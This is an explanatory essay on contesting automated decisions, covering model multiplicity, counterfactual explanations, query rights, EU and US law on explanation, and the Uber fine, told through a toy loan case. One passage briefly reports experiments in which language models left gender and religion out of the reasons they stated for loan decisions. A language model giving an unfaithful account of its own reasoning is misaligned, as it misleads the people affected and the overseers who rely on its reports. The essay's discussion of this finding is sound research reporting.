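Estimates of how many people are affected vary widely. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models that could replace the one in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. Two models chosen at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been so high because the models also had to meet requirements other than accuracy, such as similar error rates across groups.

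*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found far more conflict in a dataset on violent reoffending that researchers often use to study the COMPAS risk score. Among models within 1% of the best one, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people. Predictions count as conflicting even if only one model differs from the rest, so the bound for many of these people may be close to zero. But the gap means that the choice of model affects predictions for African-Americans much more often.

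Disagreement between models also matters only if the score influences the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this during a real admissions round at a selective American university, with 19,545 applications. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The admission rate for these applicants was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would be large given that only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The university never used the score as a cut-off, so we can infer little from this study about a lender that does.

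Not everyone agrees that an arbitrary decision wrongs the person who receives it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrariness is not a moral concern except in special circumstances, such as when many organisations exclude the same people because they use the same algorithm or algorithms based on the same data. On this view, Ana has little to complain about if one lender happens to pick a model that refuses her and the next picks one that approves her, but she has a serious complaint if every lender refuses her because they all buy the same score.

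One way to handle people on whom the models disagree is to have humans oversee their cases, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which concerns medicine, reports that passing unstable cases to humans eliminates measurable multiplicity. This result partly follows from the method, since the models no longer decide the cases on which they disagree. The paper does not examine whether patients fare better.

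Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They describe this as a built-in appeal, because it automatically gives prisoners what a successful objection would have won. This moves the burden from prisoners, who can't see the scoring rule, to the institution. Compared with the single models they first trained for accuracy, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to about 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%.

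Singh and Castillo justify the trade-off on the grounds that the decisions are punitive, and it is harder to justify for loans. A lender with this policy would approve Ana, but it would also approve anyone else favoured by only one model in a hundred. The more models it trained, the more people it would have to approve.

### Facts the model never considered

Suppose Ana really did owe 6, but had signed a contract for a better-paid job starting next month. The toy rule has no input for future income, so the refusal would follow correctly from her data even though she might be a good borrower. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would reverse the correct decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts, handwritten notes and a version history of her essay.

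They base this on the principle of total evidence, stated by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that a perfectly accurate model makes no more normatively wrong decisions on average when it takes extra facts into account. As stated, the theorem counts every error equally, so it can fail unless the decision threshold is one half. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and 150 of its 200 applicants would repay. If it can't tell the applicants apart, it approves them all and makes 50 bad loans. If an extra fact divides them into 100 people with a 65% chance of repaying and 100 with an 85% chance, the lender refuses the first group, 65 of whom would have repaid, and makes 15 bad loans to the second, for a total of 80 errors.

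The extra fact still helps the lender by the lender's own standards. A threshold of 70% implies that a bad loan costs the lender 7 for every 3 that a wrong refusal costs. At that ratio, the errors cost 350 without the fact and 195 + 105 = 300 with it. So the principle holds, but a lender that follows it may turn away more people who would have repaid.

Overruling evidence is also hard to use. The model can't estimate how much a job contract improves Ana's chances if its developers never trained it on job contracts, so she has to persuade a person. She will naturally mention the new job and not the expensive divorce, and the lender may reasonably discount a file to which she has added only good news. Freiesleben and colleagues think such evidence deserves most attention when the model is inaccurate in general or uncertain about the individual. For example, if 38 of 100 models would approve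 Ana, a signed contract could reasonably change the decision.

Huang and Grote treat a similar problem as a failure to generalise, in which a model with a good overall record is wrong about one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows him that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern makes sense for most people. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him identify which fact to bring up, provided he knows about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own condition. If the hospital had sent him a counterfactual about his sleep instead, he might never have thought of his thalassemia.

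### Enough for a review or enough to win

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, mainly because they set a lower standard of evidence. They distinguish evidence that justifies a review (the triggering standard) from evidence that justifies reversing the decision (the overturn standard). They adopt the triggering standard, so an applicant only has to show a serious possibility of error. The German applicant who could have had a loan by asking for 38 more doesn't have enough evidence to reverse the refusal, but he has good reason to demand a review. The lender can then examine the model and the data, which the applicant can't do himself.

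Discrimination complaints are different because they don't depend on showing that the model made a bad prediction. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, he can complain that race made the difference without showing whether the rejection or the hypothetical interview was the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical grounds out of their analysis, but recognise that a decision can be epistemically correct and still discriminatory, because the data may reflect past discrimination.

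A counterfactual often supplies only part of the case that a decision was wrong. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and that it didn't affect his work. Huang and Grote note that Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant might receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

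A counterfactual can prove discrimination even if another counterfactual involves a smaller change. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, who would have been hired if he had either one more year of experience or been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change would tell him only about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes a feature the employer should not have used.

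Checking for all of these takes many counterfactuals, because features can matter in combination. Suppose an applicant is 5 points short, and the model adds 3 points for being white and 3 for being a man. Neither change alone would get her the interview, but both together would. With two inadmissible features, each of which has one alternative value, there are three combinations to test. With n such features there are

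2ⁿ − 1

combinations, which is 31 for five features, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are not the cheap solution they seem to be. A computer could run a thousand tests in moments and report only the ones that changed the decision, so for short lists of features the cost matters less than who chooses the tests. The growth is a bigger obstacle for an affected person who has to ask one question at a time.

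### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people run a limited number of their own tests, which would draw on things only the applicant knows. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sets out such a right in detail. A person could ask for access within 30 days of an unfavourable decision and submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the model that made it. She would see the scores but not the model's inner workings.

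An applicant would have grounds for an appeal if, for example, an irrelevant change turned her rejection into an acceptance or moved her by more than 15 percentile points. In Stewart's example, a hiring system with a cut-off of 0.60 gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but it would not have to hire her. It might reply that recent training matters for the job, and someone independent would have to judge whether that was true.

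Fifty queries are enough to test every combination of five yes-or-no features, which takes 31 queries, but not every combination of six, which takes 63. Stewart estimates that standard tests of protected characteristics would take 10 to 15 queries, leaving the rest for a person to test their own suspicions. Ana would need only one query, using her true debt.

Queries are limited because the answers can reveal too much. If the toy lender returned scores, someone could work out its weights with four well-chosen queries. A real model is much harder to copy, but Huang and Grote warn that people might reconstruct one from its answers or infer sensitive information about the people whose data trained it. Known privacy protections work only if the number of queries is limited. A cap on each person does little to stop a group, since a thousand refused applicants with 50 queries each could submit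 50,000. Pooling queries this way would be useful if the applicants were helping a charity look for discrimination, but dangerous if they were working for a competitor.

People could also use what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote worry that those who are already privileged would do this best, which could deepen inequality over time. Stewart thinks the cap makes gaming manageable, and proposes giving only licensed representatives access for sensitive uses such as fraud detection. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version of a model behave better than the real one, much as carmakers cheated in emissions tests. To counter this, Stewart proposes unannounced inspections, compulsory logs, and penalties for treating test queries differently.

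Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases about automated decisions. People who had at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, while those without access won 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. People with access won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challenges by people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

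The pattern fits the view that people need evidence more than explanations, but it can't show that access causes success. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and courts may order disclosure mainly in strong cases. One person did all the coding, and counted a case as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close to having a good case. The sample of cases without access is also tiny, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of those cases that had ended. The survey covers legal and regulatory disputes, not the ordinary complaints the query right is meant for.

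Even a generous right to ask questions leaves the affected person with most of the work. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about her own life than any doctor but doesn't know which parts of it matter. They suggest that case workers who understand the model, the law and earlier complaints could help people choose their queries. They leave open how much this should cost. For a mistake like the one in Ana's file, the easiest arrangement is for the lender to show her the recorded debt before it decides, when correcting it takes one phone call and nobody has a refusal to defend.

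## What the law entitles people to

Showing Ana the debt on file would cost the lender little. But a lender that would rather not reopen its decisions has no reason to offer, so she may need a legal right to demand it. In the European Union, three laws could help her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone whose personal data an organisation handles. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers people who apply for consumer loans. The AI Act of 2024 covers people affected by AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In the United States, her main rights come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, both from the 1970s.

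| Right | What triggers it | What the organisation must provide | What the person can do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to data | A request, whether or not there was a decision | A copy of the person's data | Complain to a data protection authority or sue |
| GDPR, information about the logic | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | Complain to a data protection authority or sue |
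| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review | Use the remedies in national law |
| AI Act | An adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a market surveillance authority |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | Complain to a federal agency or sue |
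| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A refusal based wholly or partly on a credit report | The credit bureau's name and notice of the right to see and dispute the report | Complain to a federal agency, or sue a bureau that mishandles a dispute |

### A copy of the file

Ana may be able to find the mistake without an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask the lender for a copy of the data it holds about her, and the lender normally has a month to reply. She would see the recorded debt of 6, and Article 16 would oblige the lender to correct it. She has these rights whether a clerk or a model refused her, and she doesn't have to suspect an error before she asks.

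But correcting the file doesn't reverse the refusal, and neither article obliges the lender to decide again. The file also doesn't contain the scoring rule, so Ana couldn't tell from it that a debt of 4 would have brought her to 50 points. To find that out, she needs Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, along with their significance and likely consequences.

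Article 22 defines those decisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

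### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Lawyers argued for years about whether these articles entitle people to the reasons for a decision made about them. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi made the best-known case against such a right in 2017. They pointed out that Articles 13 and 14, which often require organisations to provide information before they have decided anything, use the same wording as Article 15(1)(h). If that wording means the same thing in all three articles, it can only require a general description of the system.

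Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. A general description would not tell Ana whether she had anything to contest. On this reading, the purpose of the right determines what it covers, even though the binding text never mentions an explanation.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that national courts mostly took the narrower view. The Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights that a system applied across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Ana would also need her own figures to work out her score from general weights under the toy rule. Even with both, she could not work out her score from a complex model, because income might have the largest general weight when her credit history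 had decided her case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the dispute in February 2025, in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it.

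### When the score comes from another company

Before that ruling, the Court had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit bureau. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

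If that were right, Article 15(1)(h) would be nearly useless to people refused because of a bureau's score. The bank would have made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the bureau, which did know, would have made no decision to explain. The Court closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

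The ruling still leaves lenders room to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. A lender that considers a bureau's score alongside many other facts may not draw strongly on it, and the lender's own decision can fall outside Article 22 if a clerk has a real say in the outcome. An applicant can't observe how heavily the lender relied on the score or how much say the clerk had, so the lender can dispute whether she is entitled to an explanation before it has to give one.

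### Why handing over the algorithm is not enough

The Dun & Bradstreet case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which wouldn't tell her enough about how it had reached the result. An Austrian court ruled that the company owed her more information, but she had trouble enforcing the ruling because nobody had settled what the company had to disclose.

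The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy for her to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough.

The words "actually applied" also mean that a general account of how credit scores work isn't enough, however plausible. The lender would have to tell Ana which of her figures it used and how they affected her score. For the toy rule, it could do this in one sentence that lists her three figures, their weights and the threshold of 50. The standard is harder to meet for a model that its own developers can't follow, because the Court requires both accuracy and simplicity but doesn't say how much accuracy an organisation may give up for simplicity.

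The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives organisations a practical way to comply. But the Court did not say which change the organisation must describe, or who chooses it. A lender could therefore follow the suggestion by telling Ana only how a different income would have affected the result, so she would do better to request her data as well.

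### Trade secrets

Companies that refuse to explain a score usually appeal to trade secrecy. Górski reports that people in Germany and Austria have used the GDPR to seek formulas, algorithms or even full source code. Courts have generally held that companies need not give applicants enough information to recalculate their own scores. In practice, companies have had to disclose the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation, but not the exact parameters.

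Under the 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must send the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. Before the judgment, companies could often decide for themselves what counted as secret. Austria had a law that generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that a member state can't decide the balance in advance for every case.

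American courts have sometimes been more willing to accept secrecy. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a defendant's COMPAS risk score at sentencing, even though its method was secret. Górski notes that the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. When a score is only one of several considerations, the defendant can at least challenge the others. The European procedure has the advantage that someone independent sees the secret part. But an authority that examines a formula in private can't know, as Ana does, that one of the figures fed into it belongs to a stranger.

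### A broader right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has given people in the European Union who apply for consumer credit a right that applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The assessment doesn't have to be fully automated, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having a clerk approve each result. Górski considers this much clearer than the GDPR, under which it took a court ruling to establish that a credit bureau's score could count as a decision.

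An applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. For Ana, the review matters as much as the explanation because it lets her submit the correct figure. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's database, Article 19 also requires the lender to identify the database and the categories of data it considered.

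However, the lender reviews its own decision, and the directive doesn't require the lender to change it. If the lender refuses to explain or review the decision, the consequences depend on national law, because the directive binds member states, which must write the right, the complaint procedure and the penalties into their own legislation. The directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, where applicants have the most at stake.

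Another paragraph of Article 18 may prove just as important. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Applicants can judge the explanation against this standard. If the toy lender has to disclose that it awards a point for every year at the same address, the tenants who move whenever their rent goes up can ask how that is relevant to their finances.

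### Whether the delay of the AI Act reaches Article 86

On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission lists decisions that nobody can trace among its reasons for the law, and notes that people may be unable to tell whether a hiring or benefits decision unfairly disadvantaged them. Article 86 of the Act entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system owes the explanation, not the company that built it. The article covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring and recruitment software. It applies even where a person made the final decision, if that person based it on the system's output.

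Article 86 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, even though the European Union postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the clause that sets the new dates doesn't mention it, so it keeps the Act's general start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment didn't change that date.

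Article 86 formally applies already, but two other provisions may leave it with almost no systems to cover. One is Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Article 6 is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not Article 6 applies.

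Article 111 is the bigger obstacle. It makes the Act apply to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date of December 2027 "only if" the systems undergo significant design changes from that date onwards. Read literally, this exempts every scoring system in use in late 2026 from Article 86 until it undergoes such a change. According to a recital in the amending law, the exemption also covers later units of the same model if a single unit was on the market in time. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

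A court might read the exemption more narrowly. Its stated purpose is to spare companies from redesigning or recertifying products they already sell, and explaining a decision to an applicant requires neither. But the exemption refers to the whole regulation, and the drafters could easily have excluded Article 86 from it. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* describes the treatment of existing systems as a structural gap in the law. The delay widens that gap by giving companies sixteen more months to bring systems to market under the old terms.

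Borrowers may get little from Article 86 even after 2027. It applies only to the extent that European law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. This seems right for ordinary consumer loans but less convincing for mortgages, which the directive excludes. A person refused a mortgage by a clerk who followed a score might still need Article 86. Job applicants and benefit claimants probably have the most to gain, because their cases usually involve a manager or official and so may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

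Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets someone whose employer or bank ignores Article 86 complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in each country. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision but doesn't act as an appeal body, so a complaint could lead to action against the lender and still leave Ana without a new decision.

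### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. An applicant who doesn't get proper reasons can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

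An applicant can still learn very little from the reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The lender could write "length of residence" without saying whether Ana had lived at her address for too short a time. The lender also doesn't have to state the figure it used, so a notice that cites her debts need not mention the 6.

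The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Compared with all applicants, Ana loses most on income, as her Shapley values showed. Suppose people who only just pass have an average income of 29, a debt of 3 and 2 years at their address, for a score of 58 − 9 + 2 = 51. Compared with them, Ana gains 2 points on income, loses 9 on debt and neither gains nor loses on years, so debt is the only reason. With three inputs, Ana would probably see debt on the list either way, but a lender with hundreds of inputs could keep it out of the top four by comparing her with all applicants instead.

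In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also said that a lender may not simply tick the closest box on the agency's sample form if that box doesn't describe the real reason. The circulars interpret the law and create no new duties. If an administration withdraws them, lenders lose a clear warning, but the Act and Regulation B still require them to give specific reasons.

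The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives Ana her best chance of finding the mistake. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied it and tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy. She would find the stranger's debt in the report and could dispute it, and the bureau would normally have 30 days to investigate. This procedure doesn't involve the model. It has the same weakness as access under the GDPR, since the lender doesn't have to reopen her application after the bureau corrects the report.

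These laws don't give people a general right to reasons for automated decisions in areas such as hiring, and some states have tried to create one. Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, would have given people reasons for adverse decisions, a chance to correct their data and an appeal to a human where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect. California's privacy regulator completed rules in 2025 that let people ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them, and it gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover only systems that replace or largely replace human judgment, and they let businesses withhold trade secrets. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers.

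### How authorities have enforced these rights

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about individuals. According to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers without an account lost their income from Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making these decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022.

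Uber told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate, that its policies included human review and that it would appeal, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The only larger fine under the GDPR has been a €1.2 billion penalty against Meta for sending European users' data to the United States.

The size of the fine gives other companies a strong reason to check whether people really take part in decisions they describe as human. It does much less for the drivers, who have to claim any compensation separately. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A driver who lost an account in 2019 waited about seven years for a decision that Uber still disputes. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines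 Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that the Dutch authority had already fined the company, partly for making it needlessly complicated for drivers to see their own data.

The case also shows that an authority can most easily prove breaches that are evident from a company's procedures, such as making a decision with no human involved or not telling the drivers. To judge whether an explanation was accurate and meaningful, the authority would have had to look more closely at how the software treated individual drivers. Berlin's data protection authority came closer to judging this in 2023, when it fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had refused a credit card to a man with a high income and a good credit record. The bank described its scoring in general terms but wouldn't tell him why it had refused him.

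The European Union's newer directive on platform work should shorten the wait for people who work through platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect, and it has two weeks to answer a request for review. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation. None of the laws described above would give Ana this combination of reasons, a deadline and a remedy.

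### Explanations that satisfy the law but not the applicant

Górski doubts that technical explanations can ever do what these laws promise. A lender could formally comply by sending an applicant a list of weights that she can't connect to her own situation, and he calls the result a "regulatory fiction". The law's vagueness makes this easier, because the "logic" of a credit assessment could mean anything from the bare fact that the lender used AI to the full set of formulas. Górski expects organisations to explain as little as the law and the technology allow.

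Górski proposes that lenders justify their decisions instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. A judge, for example, has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but not how she thought of it. He adds that a Polish court may rely on an expert's opinion but can't justify its judgment merely by noting that the expert holds it. By analogy, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a score.

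In a justification of this kind, the lender would tell Ana that it recorded a debt of 6, explain why it counts debt so heavily and show how this led to the refusal. She could dispute each step. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, already advise organisations to give similar explanations, covering which categories of data they used, why these are relevant, how they built a person's profile and how they used it in the decision.

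Górski's evidence against explanations from methods such as LIME and SHAP is stronger than his evidence for justifications. In earlier studies by him and his colleagues, lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of these methods, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. If trained lawyers struggle, most loan applicants will too. But he doesn't test whether applicants understand justifications better or win more disputes with them.

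Separating justification from discovery also carries a risk that Górski underestimates. A higher court can overturn a judgment that the judge's stated reasons don't support, whatever actually moved her, so those reasons constrain her. A lender's letter has no such safeguard. If the lender's model had marked Ana down because of where she shops, the lender could still write a persuasive letter about her debts. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft these justifications, with logical rules to keep them consistent with how the scoring system works. He recognises that such models make things up. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, models also left gender and religion out of their stated reasons. A justification is useful evidence only if it describes what the lender did, which is why the Court's phrase "actually applied" matters.

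Some researchers have instead asked which technical methods come closest to meeting the law. Sovrano and colleagues translated Article 86 into a list of properties that an explanation should have. In their reading, it must name only inputs that influenced the decision, omit none that did, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. Resistance to manipulation counts for half as much as stability, and the explanation doesn't have to cover the model's full rationale. They divided their ratings of ten methods by 5 and averaged them within three groups. The final score is the average of the three groups. For SHAP, it is

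(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

where the three numbers stand for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. This puts SHAP first for Article 86. Anchors comes second with 0.68, mostly because its rules are so short, while the same arithmetic gives the counterfactual program DiCE 0.67 and LIME only 0.4.

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised all of them based on the literature. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights left the ranking the same, but the ratings could also be wrong, and a few small changes to them would reorder everything below first place. They state that a high score doesn't prove compliance. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues were more pessimistic. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), they compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas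 of European law and concluded that current methods don't fully satisfy them, mainly because it is hard to establish that an explanation is correct.

The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. SHAP comes first, but the Court's own suggestion resembles a counterfactual, and an applicant might find a chart of Shapley values as hard to understand as the formula the Court rejected. Sovrano and colleagues do not assess presentation and assume that an organisation can simplify the output afterwards. Their reading of Article 86 would also allow an explanation to omit part of the rationale, which could mislead someone refused on several independent grounds, like the family that applied for public housing. None of the properties covers whether the explanation includes the model's input data, so a method could get the highest score without Ana learning about the 6.

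## Testing, audits and simpler models as complements or substitutes

The laws that might help Ana rely heavily on explanations, but there are other ways to check a lender. A regulator can measure how often the lender's model is wrong, and an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of applicants. The lender can keep better records, let staff overturn refusals or switch to a simpler model. Some philosophers think these checks make explanation unnecessary, while other critics think explanation achieves little without them.

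### Trusting a system without understanding it

The best-known argument that explanation is unnecessary comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it still helped their patients. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI should likewise be judged by its results. According to the summary of this argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), doctors often don't know the causes of a disease well, and if they insist on an explainable system over a more accurate one, they leave diseases undiagnosed and put patients through needless tests. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients have a disease. If an opaque system finds 95 of them and an explainable one finds 85, with equally few false alarms, a hospital that insists on the explainable system misses ten more cases.

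A plausible explanation can also be false. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Some critics have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to that charge.

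Buijsman describes a stricter version of the argument, by Durán and Jongsma, in which reliability depends on expert knowledge as well as test results. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people can trust a system they don't understand if it is both reliable and justifiable, meaning roughly that someone can give an acceptable ethical defence of how its use distributes benefits and harms. They imagine an algorithm that ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is in place 57, would gain little from a list of the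 factors behind his rank, because the whole ranking needs an ethical defence. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee trust in it. If an otherwise fair algorithm cut patients' chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, they could understand it perfectly and would trust it less.

These arguments refute the claim that nobody should ever use a system they can't understand. But the comparison with drugs works less well for loans, because when a lender refuses someone, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. A doctor can see whether a patient's pain stops, and try something else if it doesn't.

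### A good record and a single case

Suppose tests show that 95% of the refusals made by a lender's model are correct. Of every 1,000 applicants it refuses, 50 should have got a loan. The 95% figure is a good reason for the lender to use the model, but it is the same for all 1,000, so a refused applicant can't use it to work out whether she is one of the 50.

Defenders of reliability could answer that no procedure is perfect. Buijsman connects their view with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the usual example. But trials reach the right result partly because defendants can present evidence and higher courts can correct errors. Buijsman argues that people need similar ways to correct automated decisions, and that they can't dispute the reasoning behind a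 decision without knowing what it was.

Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal in an American federal court, where the judges assess a trial judge's stated reasons rather than her actual motives. They explain that appeal judges usually accept the facts that the trial court found. A similar review of Ana's refusal could therefore miss a factual error. If the lender had recorded a stranger's debt as hers, its reasons could be excellent and the refusal would still be wrong. Justification works only if somebody has checked the facts, and Ana can do that once she knows which debt the lender recorded.

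Buijsman also objects that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people use its outputs in unexpected ways. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, mostly because they ignored it when they disagreed with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they made less effort. But these results support testing the people and the system together more than they support explanation. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods have done little to improve such decisions, although explanations designed to make an output easy to check have done better. He also accepts that if people still make better decisions with an opaque system,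 an argument from outcomes favours using it.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

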